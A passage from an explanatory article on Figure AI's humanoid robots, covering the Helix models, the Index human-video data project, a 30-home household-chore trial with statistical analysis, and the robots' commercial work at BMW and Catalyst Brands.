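| System 1 (movements) | 200 | 80 million | The same 500 hours, after its vision component had trained in simulation |
| System 0 (balance) | 1,000 | 10 million | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, practiced in simulation |

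Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. The sizes and training data given for Systems 1 and 2 are those of the first Helix, and Figure did not give new ones for Helix 02.

The 500 hours of recordings had no instructions attached, so Figure showed clips to another AI model and asked it for the instruction that would have produced each action. A clip of a towel dropping into a basket might get the label "put the towel in the basket". Engineers then trained Systems 1 and 2 together to reproduce the operators' movements. They gave System 1 slightly out-of-date vectors because the slower System 2 always lags behind on a real robot.

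Figure trained System 0 separately. The company mapped recordings of human motion onto the robot's joints and had simulated robots practice copying the movements in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Engineers randomly varied the conditions in these environments because a simulated floor never behaves exactly like a real one, and a network that has coped with many different simulated floors is more likely to cope with a real one.

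Nvidia also uses a layered design. Its open model for humanoids, *GR00T N1* (2025), pairs a vision-language module with a separate network that generates the movements.

### Why engineers don't program each movement

Engineers have traditionally written one controller for a humanoid robot's walking and another for handling objects, with fixed rules for switching between them. To move a towel, the robot would walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure argues that these switches are slow and fail easily because the arms and legs affect each other. Lifting something changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach.

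The possible situations also multiply, as the hand poses did in Adcock's argument at Dreamforce. A programmer who allows for ten ways a towel might lie, ten table heights and ten basket positions has 1,000 combinations to handle, and adding ten kinds of towel makes 10,000. Formulas can shorten the list for rigid objects, but they rely on descriptions that Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls "brittle and unreliable" for soft things like towels.

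A network can instead use examples to learn which situations are alike. With the same design that had handled packages, Helix learned to trace a towel's edge with the robot's thumb and to put the extras back when it picked up several towels at once.

Figure says System 0, a learned controller, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The line count suggests how much work it takes to program a humanoid's body by hand, but it isn't evidence that the new controller is better.

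Other companies combine the two approaches. Boston Dynamics controls its Atlas humanoid with a neural network that takes in images and natural-language instructions. To record the network's training examples, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot through a conventional, model-based controller.

### No internet of movements

Robots that learn from examples need someone to supply those examples. Developers of language models could use decades of writing already online, but Figure complained in *Project Go-Big* that there was no "YouTube for robot behaviors". YouTube itself has plenty of cooking and cleaning videos, but they are usually filmed from across the room and don't record how far each finger bent or how hard it pressed.

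Teleoperation captures the movements because the robot logs the position of every joint while the operator steers it. But it is slow, since each hour of data requires a robot and at least an hour of an operator's time. One person working full-time would need about three months to record the 500 hours of data used to train the first Helix model. Figure described that dataset as less than 5% of the size of earlier datasets for vision-language-action models.

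A home robot also needs varied training data. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, called generalization the field's biggest challenge, ahead of agility or dexterity. Generalization here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. A robot trained on ten thousand recordings from one kitchen might work very well there and still fail in the kitchen next door.

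In September 2025, Figure announced Project Go-Big, an attempt to get a large amount of varied training data from videos that people film from their own point of view. Humanoids are well suited to learning from these videos because their cameras and limbs are roughly where a person's eyes and limbs are. Brookfield, an asset manager that had just invested in Figure, offered access to its properties, which include more than 100,000 homes, 500 million square feet of offices and 160 million square feet of warehouses and other logistics space.

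The first result was in navigation. Figure trained Helix on videos of people moving around Brookfield homes, and the robot could then follow requests such as "go to the fridge" without any robot demonstrations of the task. But the network only had to output a direction, a speed and a rate of turn, whereas Helix controls 35 degrees of freedom in the upper body alone. The experiment was good evidence that a robot can learn to navigate a room from human video, but it did not test whether a robot can learn to use its hands the same way.

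### Index

Figure tried buying more data, but its *Introducing Index* reported that no vendor could supply the quantity, variety and quality the company needed. So Figure built a phone app to collect videos directly from the public. The app ran for four months under another name before Figure launched it as Index in August 2026.

Contributors, whom Figure calls Creators, film themselves working at home or in a business. Customers can also book a Creator to come and do their chores. The Creator films that job from his or her own viewpoint, according to *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

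The project has grown quickly. The August numbers below come from Figure, and the later ones from Koetsier, who has reported on Index since its launch.

| | August 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 44,000 | 115,000 | 210,000 |
| Countries | 108 | not given | 112 |
| Videos collected | 16 million | not given | 37.5 million |
| Video arriving each second | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 81 minutes |

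At the November rate, contributors take about six minutes to supply 500 hours of video, as much as the first Helix's whole set of robot recordings. Figure cannot use all of it. Automated filters remove poor footage, and human analysts check samples for attempts to cheat the filters. The software then discards clips too similar to ones it already has, balances the mix of tasks and adds written captions.

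In August Figure counted 373 different tasks and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours. That averages fewer than nine hours per environment, which should make it harder for the network to succeed by memorizing a few homes.

By August, Figure had paid contributors $15 million. That averages about 94 cents for each of the 16 million videos, though clips vary in length and Figure may not pay for them all. The company did not give an hourly rate in its launch post, so it is hard to tell whether the pay is good.

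Figure is open about what the videos are for. At the launch, it told contributors and customers that people come to clean homes today but "eventually, a robot will do everything for you." It is less clear what contributors knew during the four months before the app was called Index.

A bigger problem is that some people appear in the videos without having signed up. A camera worn while making beds can record a child, a prescription label or a letter from the bank. Figure gives serving guests at a café as an example of a suitable task, but those guests have not signed up. A customer who books a visiting worker may accept the filming while a roommate or an elderly parent does not.

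Figure's analysts see some of this footage because their job includes checking it. Figure did not explain in its posts on Go-Big and Index how it gets consent from bystanders, whether it blurs faces or how long it keeps the videos. Deleting a video later might not resolve the privacy concerns either, since a network already trained on it would keep whatever it learned.

### Helix 2.5

Helix 2.5, which Figure presented on September 17, 2026, was the first public test of what a robot had learned from Index. Engineers had built Helix 02 from a model already trained on images and text, but they started Helix 2.5 with random weights, so it knew nothing at first, and pretrained it on Index alone. The news outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) described the change in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

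Figure then adapted the pretrained network to three chores: tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, pointed out that this produced a separate version for each chore, trained on examples of that chore from other places. So "zero-shot", Figure's term for the test, means only that the homes and objects were new to the robot. In 2025 Figure had promoted the first Helix as a single network that didn't need to be adapted to particular tasks.

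To measure what the videos contributed, Figure trained a second set of networks with the same design and chore examples, but without Index. Pretraining raised the success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%. Because the two sets of networks differed only in pretraining, this is strong evidence that human video helps.

The comparison is weaker evidence that Index is the best way to start, because the other networks had no pretraining. Figure could also have compared Helix 2.5 with a network pretrained on images and text from the internet, as Helix 02 was. That pretraining can help a robot interpret indirect requests. When someone asked the first Helix to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus. A network that has learned only from captioned chores may be worse at such requests, and tasks with toys, towels and beds would not reveal this.

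腾讯科技 also reported that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so Figure had not pretrained the network mainly on those chores. Still, even a small share of Index is a lot of video. At the August rate, 1.9% of one day's uploads is about 820 hours, though some of that would not pass the filters.

Because of the pretraining, Helix 2.5 also needed half as much data on each chore to do about as well as a version of Helix 02 that had trained in the places where Figure tested it. If this holds for other chores, Figure will need much less data to add a new skill.

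### Does more video make a better robot?

Figure also looked for a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of training data and a network's performance. It pretrained four models that differed only in the amount of Index data used, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. It then measured each model's loss, a score for how far its predictions of the robot's next movement are from the correct ones.

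The loss fell smoothly with every doubling of the data. Before training the largest model, Figure used the smaller ones to forecast its loss, and the error was 0.54% of the total change in loss across the eightfold range.

According to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026), this means Figure can predict how much better its robots will get before it invests in more computing power. That goes further than the experiment, in which Figure forecast only the loss. The loss can change at a very different rate from how often a robot finishes a chore. If a robot succeeds at each step of a 15-step chore 95% of the time, it will finish the whole chore in 46% of attempts (0.95<sup>15</sup>). At 98% per step, it will finish in 74%.

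So a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference, which favors Figure's approach. But the loss is an average over all the robot's movements, and a few of them matter far more than the rest. A network could get better at predicting how the arm swings through the air without getting better at predicting how the fingers close on the edge of the towel.

The range was also short, since eight times as much data is only three doublings. Figure says it is on a path to collecting 100 times as much as it had in August, which would be between six and seven doublings. Similar relations have held over much wider ranges for language models, so Figure has reason to keep collecting data, but four models are not enough to show where the gains from household video will level off.

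### Helix 3 and "baby AGI"

In early November 2026, Adcock told employees, and then the public, that Figure might have created the first flicker of general intelligence in a robot. Koetsier reported that Adcock called it "baby AGI" and the most significant moment of his career in robotics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Adcock was talking about a new model trained on Index data. It is probably Helix 3, which he was promoting later that month, although Koetsier does not name it in the summary.

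Figure has published far less about Helix 3 than about earlier versions. In early December, Modern Robotics still listed independent test results among the things to watch for. Elon Musk had said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged and would fail if someone moved the table. On November 23, Adcock replied with a 41-second video in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple, then locates it again when a person shifts the table. The clip is a reasonable reply to that complaint, but the task is far from a demonstration of general intelligence. The "baby AGI" claim will be hard to assess until Figure reports how the model performs on many tasks it was not trained for.

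### The computing deal with Nscale

Training on this much video takes a lot of computing power. "We are largely constrained by data and compute," Adcock said when Figure and Nscale announced their deal on September 3, 2026. The companies intend to expand the initial $3.5 billion agreement to more than $6 billion, with up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Modern Robotics. The chips are due from the second half of 2027, and none were used for Helix 2.5 or the model Adcock announced in November.

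Koetsier (2026) pointed out in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* that Figure had raised only $1.9 billion in total when it signed the agreement. The agreement runs for several years, so Figure does not need all the money at once, but it will probably have to raise more or start earning much more from its robots.

Dina (2026), in *Nscale Figure deal*, reported that Nscale is also taking a stake in Figure and that Nvidia has invested in both companies. Nvidia could therefore get some of its investment back as payment for chips. Such financing is common and doesn't make the chips less useful, but the deal is weaker evidence of confidence in Figure because Nscale and Nvidia both stand to gain from Figure's spending.

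### Can video teach a robot to use its hands?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that Figure and its competitors are collecting the wrong data. Brooks taught at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum. He argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that people depend on touch to handle objects and that video does not record touch.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times longer than usual to light a match, even though she could see normally and had done it many times before. Video of her lighting a match with and without numbed fingertips would look much the same, but it would not record the sense of touch that made the difference.

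Brooks also responded to people who point to the success of AI trained on huge amounts of speech, images and text. Engineers had spent decades learning to capture and store those kinds of data in forms that keep what matters to people. They have no comparable way to record touch, so he thinks a company could collect any amount of video and still lack the information it needs. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

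Video contains some clues about force, such as a sponge flattening when someone squeezes it or a wrist dipping under a heavy pan. People also learn a lot by watching others, but a person who watches someone crack an egg has already spent years touching things. A network that starts from random weights lacks that experience.

Figure's own engineering supports part of what Brooks says, because the company would not have needed to build touch sensors into Figure 03's fingertips if cameras were enough. Figure credited those sensors and the palm cameras with making four new tasks possible for Helix 02: unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a pill out of an organizer, pushing exactly 5 milliliters from a syringe and picking metal parts out of a cluttered box. All four are hard for a robot hand, and the syringe in particular needs careful control of force.

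The four tasks count against the broader claim in Brooks's title, that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity, but not against his argument about video, because the robot had touch sensing. Figure also published the tasks as demonstrations, without success rates. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* made a similar complaint about the main Helix 02 video, in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, because Figure did not report how many attempts the robot needed.

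Helix 2.5 is a better test of learning from video, and its results are harder for Brooks to explain. Pretraining on recordings that contain no touch data made the robot several times more likely to finish chores it does with its hands. But toys, towels and bedding don't need careful handling. A robot can grip a towel too hard or a few centimeters from the corner and still fold it, but the same mistake with an egg or a wine glass would end the task.

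Other companies have mostly added human video to robot data instead of replacing it. Physical Intelligence further trained a model that had already learned from robots, using a mixture of robot recordings and human video and treating the person as another kind of robot. The position of the person's hands in space stood in for the robot's movements, so the model could learn from the video where a hand should go, but not how hard it should press. Boston Dynamics still uses teleoperation for tasks ranging from detailed finger work to walking and reaching.

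A likely compromise is for robots to learn what to do and roughly how to move from video, and how hard to grip from practice with touch sensors. Figure could already test this by pretraining two robots on the same video, switching off one robot's fingertip sensors, and comparing how often each gets the pill out of the box or empties the syringe to the right mark. It did not include such a comparison when it presented Helix 02.

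## How well do the robots do housework in unfamiliar homes?

In Figure's largest published test, its robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds in homes that were new to them. Figure reported the results on September 17, 2026. A year earlier, a reporter at the company's headquarters watched its robots get stuck on single towels more often than not, so they have improved a lot. But they still fail too often to do a day's housework without someone nearby.

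### The 30-home trial

Figure rented 30 homes around the San Francisco Bay Area for the trial. "The holy grail for robotics is being able to generalize," Adcock (2026) wrote when he announced the results. The robots were Figure 03s running either Helix 2.5 or the comparison networks without Index pretraining.

Figure counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. The rules and counts below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Park's Korean summary of Figure's post.

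| Chore | What the robot had to do | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet near the head of the bed, and spread the duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
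| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, but the counts on its chart work out to 8.3%. The difference is too small to affect the result. Some news reports, including *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), repeat the 9%.

The robot scored lowest at tidying toys largely because it had to pick up about 14 of them without missing one, while the other chores involved only four towels, or two pillows and two corners of a duvet. If the robot's chances with each toy are independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 implies a success rate of about 94% per toy (0.937<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.40). The same calculation gives 89% for each towel and 91% for each pillow or corner, so the robot may well have been better with a single toy than with a single towel.

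The effect of Index can also be calculated per toy. Without pretraining, the robot cleared all the toys 5% of the time, which works out to a success rate of about 81% per toy. Pretraining cut the failure rate per toy from about 19% to 6%, which made the robot eight times as likely to clear the whole room.

The time limits were generous. The robot had one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. It could therefore spend 12 minutes on four towels, which most people would fold in a minute or two, and still succeed. In one of Figure's videos it took a little over five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), which found the folding precise but slow.

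Adcock posted about four hours of footage with the results. This is far longer than a typical robot demonstration, but it can't be the whole trial, because at five minutes each, the 87 successful towel attempts alone would last more than seven hours.

### New homes, familiar chores

Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, to keep the test zero-shot. It obtained toys, towels and bedding for the tests, used an AI model to search for matching items in the training data for the three chores, and had people check the results. The robot worked with the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home.

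Staff scattered toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the beds. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the network in all 30 homes, and Park notes that it did not use results from the trial to choose that version. Doing so would have let Figure try several versions and report only the one that happened to do best. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 described the evaluation as blind, which usually means that the people scoring the attempts do not know which network they are watching.

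Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere, so the trial provides no evidence about how well they do other chores, such as loading an unfamiliar dishwasher. It also tested each chore separately, whereas a household robot would have to notice that the bed needed making, make it, and then move on to the towels.

Figure's robots did familiar chores in new places hundreds of times, but Figure did not test them on new chores. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported in its headline that others in robotics said the model could not really generalize at all. This criticism goes too far if generalizing includes doing a familiar chore in a new place, but it is fairer if generalizing means doing new chores.

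According to 智东西, Figure called the trial the first demonstration on this scale of a humanoid using its whole body in unfamiliar settings. The wording is narrow because wheeled robots with arms had already made beds and hung up towels in new homes in 2025. Legs make the job harder, since the robot has to balance while leaning over a mattress, but they also let it squeeze between a bed and a wall where a wide base might not fit.

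Figure's earlier videos had looked more impressive. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots open doors, hang up clothes, put away headphones and make a bed in under two minutes. But Fox (2026) explained in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Figure had trained earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where they would work. The robots performed smoothly in a familiar bedroom but scored 67% in unfamiliar ones, which shows why Figure needed the trial.

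An ordinary family home would probably be harder still. The published accounts mention Figure's staff but not residents, and a rented house with nobody living in it has no pets or children to get in the robot's way or undo its work. Figure also chose the homes and chores and scored the attempts itself.

### How precise is the 56%?

A trial of 420 attempts can only estimate the robot's true success rate. If the attempts were independent, the usual formula for a 95% interval would be

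p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. With p = 0.564 and n = 420, the interval runs from 52% to 61%. In other words, sampling error alone could easily account for a difference of four or five percentage points.

Attempts in the same home are not fully independent. If the robot's feet catch on a thick rug once, they will probably catch on it again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per home, which averaged 14, and ρ measures how similar the results within a home are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different homes, and 1 if they are all the same.

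Even a ρ of 0.1 would mean the 420 attempts provide about as much information as 183 independent ones. The interval would then widen to between 49% and 64%, so the true rate could be slightly under half. The comparison with the other networks would still hold, because the gap between 8% and 56% is much too large to be luck.

These intervals account only for chance, and the rented homes may have been easier than most, for instance because they had more floor space or fewer belongings. Tests in thirty homes in one metropolitan area also can't show how the robot would do in a small apartment in Tokyo or a farmhouse with uneven floors.

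### From one chore to a full day

At a success rate of 56% per chore, the robot would complete three chores in a row about 18% of the time (0.564<sup>3</sup>) if each attempt succeeded independently. Using the separate rates for toys, towels and beds gives about 17%.

Now suppose a household wants ten chores done each day.

| Success rate per chore | Chance that all ten succeed | Average failures |
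|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.3% | More than four a day |
| 90% | 35% | One a day |
| 93.3% | 50% | Two every three days |
| 99% | 90% | One every ten days |
| 99.9% | 99% | One every hundred days |

At the trial's success rate, the robot would complete all its chores for the day less than once in ten months. Even at a 90% success rate, which would be remarkable in an unfamiliar home, it would fail at least one chore on about two days in three. It would need a 99% success rate to complete every chore on nine days out of ten.

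In practice, failures tend to cluster. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time in half of all homes and 22% of the time in the other half. The average is still 56%, but the chance of three successes in a row, averaged over the homes, rises from 18% to 37%. The robot would be fairly useful to some families and nearly useless to others, so a buyer would want to know both the average and how much the results varied between homes.

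Some failures also matter more than others. A dropped glass can cut a child's foot, while a towel left unfolded takes someone 20 seconds to fold. Figure's scoring is strict, so a robot that put away 13 toys and missed the last one had failed, though a parent might be quite happy with that result.

The robot can also recover from some of its mistakes. 智东西 described a clip in which the robot missed its grasp on the last object in a living room, changed its angle and tried again. 腾讯科技 reported that a robot making a bed might step back or walk around to the other side after a mistake. This matters a great deal for longer jobs, because a mistake that the robot detects and corrects only delays the job, while a person has to stay close enough to check for any it doesn't detect.

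### What TIME saw in 2025

TIME's *The Robot in Your Kitchen* describes a visit to Figure's headquarters in August 2025, when the company was preparing to launch Figure 03. Reporters watched the robots in person, without video editing. Figure 02 robots, running the software intended for the new model, were folding towels and putting them in baskets. More often than not, a towel caught on the edge of the basket and the robot froze. An engineer then crumpled the towel again and restarted the attempt.

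The laundry demonstration also went badly at first. Billy Perrigo, the magazine's correspondent, watched a robot squat beside a washer-dryer with a basket in one hand and load clothes with the other. On its first two tries, it dropped something and could not pick it up. Perrigo (2025) recalled that an engineer "sheepishly" moved the fallen cloth out of sight with a litter-picker. On the third try, the robot loaded the machine without dropping anything.

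On July 30, a few days or weeks earlier, Adcock had posted a video of a Figure 02 doing the same job in his own home. Digital Trends thought the robot put the clothes in the washer with ease, although it did not yet choose a wash cycle or press the buttons. Both accounts can be accurate, because someone who films enough attempts can still get a good video of a robot that drops something on two attempts out of three.

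The visit also gives a rough measure of progress. If a robot failed with a single towel more often than not, it would have folded four in a row less than about 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>). A year later, Figure's robots folded four in a row 62% of the time, in strangers' homes rather than Figure's own building. The comparison is loose because TIME did not publish a count and the robots' hardware had also changed. Even so, the difference is hard to explain without a real improvement in the software.

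In late September 2025, TIME filmed Figure 03 loading a dishwasher, clearing clutter and folding clothes, and reported that the robot "often struggled" even in a tightly controlled setting. A person had to start the dishwasher and help if the robot dropped something. In the same video, Figure said that more data would fix almost all of these problems. The gain from Index in the 2026 trial at least partly supports this.

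Perrigo found the robots less reliable than they appeared in Figure's videos, but he was persuaded that they could improve as quickly as language models had. He thought people should prepare for humanoids to enter the workforce within years rather than decades.

### The apple and the table

In October 2026, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a competing humanoid called Optimus, made the dispute over robot videos more public. He said that nearly all complex robot demonstrations followed an arranged sequence and that people operated the robots by remote control, as 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026) reported. He argued that a true AI robot has to cope with situations it has not seen before.

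On November 18, at the TomorrowX summit, he said that a robot asked to pick up an apple from a table may no longer be able to find the apple if someone moves the table. Adcock answered on November 23 with a 41-second clip. According to 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026), the clip shows a Figure 03 picking up an apple when asked and putting it back. Staff then move the table and ask again, and the robot finds the table in its new place, walks over and picks up the apple. Adcock called this "zero shot and fully autonomous".

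If the clip is genuine, the robot wasn't simply repeating a recorded movement, because it would then have reached for the place where the apple used to be. But a person could still have been controlling it remotely, and the clip doesn't show how many attempts Figure made. A robot that succeeded only a quarter of the time would have a 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

The clip may not have met Musk's challenge exactly. As Notebookcheck's Marius Müller (2026) pointed out, Musk did not say whether the table moves before the robot starts reaching or while it is reaching. The second version is harder because the robot has to change its plan mid-movement. Müller also found the criticism a little ironic, given Tesla's history of supposedly autonomous demonstrations.

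Figure had published a better answer to Musk two months earlier. The 30-home trial included failures as well as successes, dozens of unfamiliar objects and a comparison between networks, none of which fit in a 41-second clip. But the trial tested only three tasks, so it does not refute his broader claim that robots cannot yet do arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar places.

Musk promised that Tesla would soon show what Optimus could do without staging or programmed movements. It had not done so by early December. The demonstration would be much more useful if Tesla let an outsider move the table and recorded every attempt.

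### Adcock's promises about homes

Adcock has set several dates for putting robots in homes. In early 2025, he said Figure would begin testing them there that year. The clearest public example is the robot that loaded laundry in his own house in July. Figure may have run other tests privately, so he may have kept this promise, but it was not visibly testing robots with ordinary customers. When Figure 03 launched in October, TIME reported that it was not ready for home use.

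Adcock then set a more ambitious target, telling TIME that he wanted the robot to do most things in a home "autonomously, all day". "We're not there yet," he said, but he thought Figure could get there in 2026. By early December 2026, Figure had not shown this publicly. Its September trial involved chores that took minutes, and the robots failed at 44% of them. 腾讯科技 noted that a Helix 02 system had run a logistics task for 200 hours, but Figure had trained that system with data from the place where it worked.

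In a *Moonshots* podcast interview published on November 16, 2026, Adcock moved the date again. He hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", but stressed that he could not promise it. Modern Robotics put the deadline at roughly May 2027.

A robot doing five-minute chores for three hours would do 36 of them. For an even chance of finishing them all without a failure, it would need to succeed at each chore about 98% of the time (0.98<sup>36</sup> ≈ 0.48). The failure rate would have to fall from 44% to 2% in the eight months between the September trial and the deadline, halving about every eight weeks. Adcock could make the target easier by letting the robot skip a chore or ask for help, but that would weaken the promise.

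Such rapid improvement is possible, since success at long tasks can rise quickly, as it did with the toys, and Figure now has a newer model, Helix 3. But most of the chips in Figure's deal with Nscale will arrive after May 2027, so the company will have to make this progress largely with the computing power it can get before then. Adcock complained on the podcast that in September 2026 "the world ran out of compute".

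Even if Figure met the deadline, consumers would get the robots only after the company had proved them safe and reliable, Adcock said, and customers would probably lease them. Modern Robotics also pointed out that nobody outside the company had independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. In a convincing test of the new promise, outsiders would choose the homes and the chores, leave the robot alone for several hours, and count everything it failed to do.

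## What paid work have the robots done, and how many exist?

Figure's best-documented commercial job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots loaded sheet metal for about 1,250 hours. The company has since built more than 1,000 Figure 03s, but it appears to keep nearly all of them on its own campus. By early December 2026 it had publicly named only two customers, BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands.

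### The dispute over the BMW "fleet"

Figure announced its agreement with BMW in January 2024. The work would proceed in stages tied to milestones, and neither company disclosed the contract's price or length. That August, BMW Group reported that Figure 02 had completed a successful trial of several weeks at Spartanburg, the carmaker's first test of humanoids in production.

In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But Fortune reported in April that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at any given time, according to BMW spokesman Steve Wilson. In February, the robot was still practicing outside production hours, picking up metal parts and putting them in place for welding. It began doing this during live production in March.

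On March 31, Adcock posted a video of a robot working in the plant and wrote, "This isn't a test". A second robot stood idle beside the first. It may have been there to take over when the first one's battery ran down, but BMW would not say. BMW also declined to comment on the differences between its account and Adcock's, and referred Fortune to him. Neither Adcock nor Figure answered Fortune's questions before the magazine published.

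"Fleet" could loosely describe several robots taking turns, and Wilson would not say how many Figure had at the plant. "End-to-end operations" is much harder to defend, because the robot was rehearsing one task after hours. Figure's later account of the project also fits BMW's version better than Adcock's, because it describes a period of testing between the robots' delivery and their full deployment.

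### Loading sheet metal

Figure reported its results when it brought the robots home, in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Each cycle of the job went like this:

1. The robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack or bin and carried them to a welding fixture, a frame that holds parts in position.
2. Once the fixture's door opened, the robot put three parts in place. It had about two seconds to place a part to within 5 millimeters.
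3. Conventional robot arms welded the parts and fed them into the main production line.

Figure 02 worked a ten-hour shift from Monday to Friday. Over the 11-month project, it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Figure wrote that it contributed to the production of more than 30,000 BMW X3s. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, which works out to one cycle per car, or three of the hundreds of metal parts in each car's body.

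At ten hours a shift, the robots' 1,250 hours come to 125 shifts of regular work, or about six months of weekdays. The rest of the 11 months presumably went to setup and testing. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so Figure's robots worked about as many hours as one person does in seven or eight months.

Figure set three goals for the job, but published its targets without saying how often the robot met them.

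| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None, but the totals imply an average of about 150 seconds |
| Cycles with all three parts loaded correctly | More than 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | None |

Dividing 1,250 hours by 30,000 cycles gives an average of 150 seconds per cycle, or about 240 cycles in a ten-hour shift. A steady 84-second pace would have allowed 428. The robot was not necessarily slow, because the running time may include early tests or waits for the fixture's door to open.

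The accuracy target was also less strict than it sounds, because at 240 cycles a shift, a 99% success rate would still leave two or three bad loads a day. The robot would have to correct those itself to meet the target of zero interventions. Figure mentions learning from "every intervention logged", which implies that people sometimes had to step in.

The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit three joints and their electronics into a narrow space that was hard to cool. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For Figure 03, the engineers removed that board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Figure called hardware failures at BMW "minimal" but gave no number.

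BMW has since confirmed the main result. In the June 2026 press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka wrote that Figure 02 had supported the production of more than 30,000 X3s, though over ten months, not 11. BMW also invited Figure back for a harder job. A carmaker can get good publicity from a humanoid robot that does little useful work, but BMW would have had less reason to continue if the first robots had disrupted its welding line.

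### Figure 03 in Hall 52

The new job is sequencing, which means putting parts in the order assembly-line workers will need them. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers. Figure 03 is supposed to pick them out and place each one in the correct slot of a trolley. The trolley then goes to a collection point, where an automated tugger train or a BMW transport robot takes the parts to the line.

Sequencing requires more judgment than loading a fixture. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* explained that the containers do not always arrive in the same position and their contents may have shifted in transit. The robot has to handle thin-walled parts carefully, step sideways while holding them in both hands, and pull a heavy metal cart on casters. In *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, Figure argued that fixed automation and ordinary robot arms could not do this work. That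 is probably true of an arm bolted to the floor, but two arms on a wheeled base could also pick parts and pull a cart across a flat factory floor.

Figure called the project a "first demonstration", and BMW wrote that Figure 03 "will now start" at Spartanburg, with development continuing there and at Figure in parallel. Both descriptions suggest an early pilot. By early December, neither company appeared to have announced that the robot was doing this job in regular production, or published any hours, parts or error rates for it.

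### Parcel sorting

Figure has tested its robots on handling parcels for longer than on any other publicly shown task. In 2025 it released a video showing an hour of "uninterrupted logistics work", in which a robot handled packages on a conveyor belt. Adcock said its networks were "approaching human speed and performance", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many*.

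The runs then got much longer. In early 2026, Diamandis, who has professional ties to Adcock, wrote in Metatrends that Figure's robots were working 67 hours in a row and had made one error. How impressive that is depends on the task and on what counts as an error. The result is very good if an error means that the robots stopped and needed help, but less impressive if a parcel in the wrong bin did not count.

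On May 13, 2026, Figure broadcast a team of robots sorting packages for an eight-hour shift. *Figure AI live-streams an 8-hour unbroken Helix-02 shift* (2026) reported that they read barcodes and routed the packages at what Adcock called "human performance levels". A Figure 03 runs for about five hours on one charge, so the robots must have taken turns or recharged during the shift.

An unedited eight-hour broadcast is much better evidence of reliability than a short clip, because the company cannot cut out the failures. But viewers still have to trust Figure that nobody controlled the robots remotely, and the accounts of these runs do not identify a customer who paid for the work. The runs show that the robots can repeat one practiced task for a long time, which is what many warehouse jobs require.

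### Catalyst Brands

Thirteen days after the broadcast, Figure announced an agreement with Catalyst Brands (2026), which owns JCPenney, Brooks Brothers and other clothing retailers and might need this skill. The partnership began at a distribution center in Reno, Nevada, that was upgraded for $40 million in 2024. The robots' first job is to help workers with the Joey Pouch, a computerized system that sorts and packs goods.

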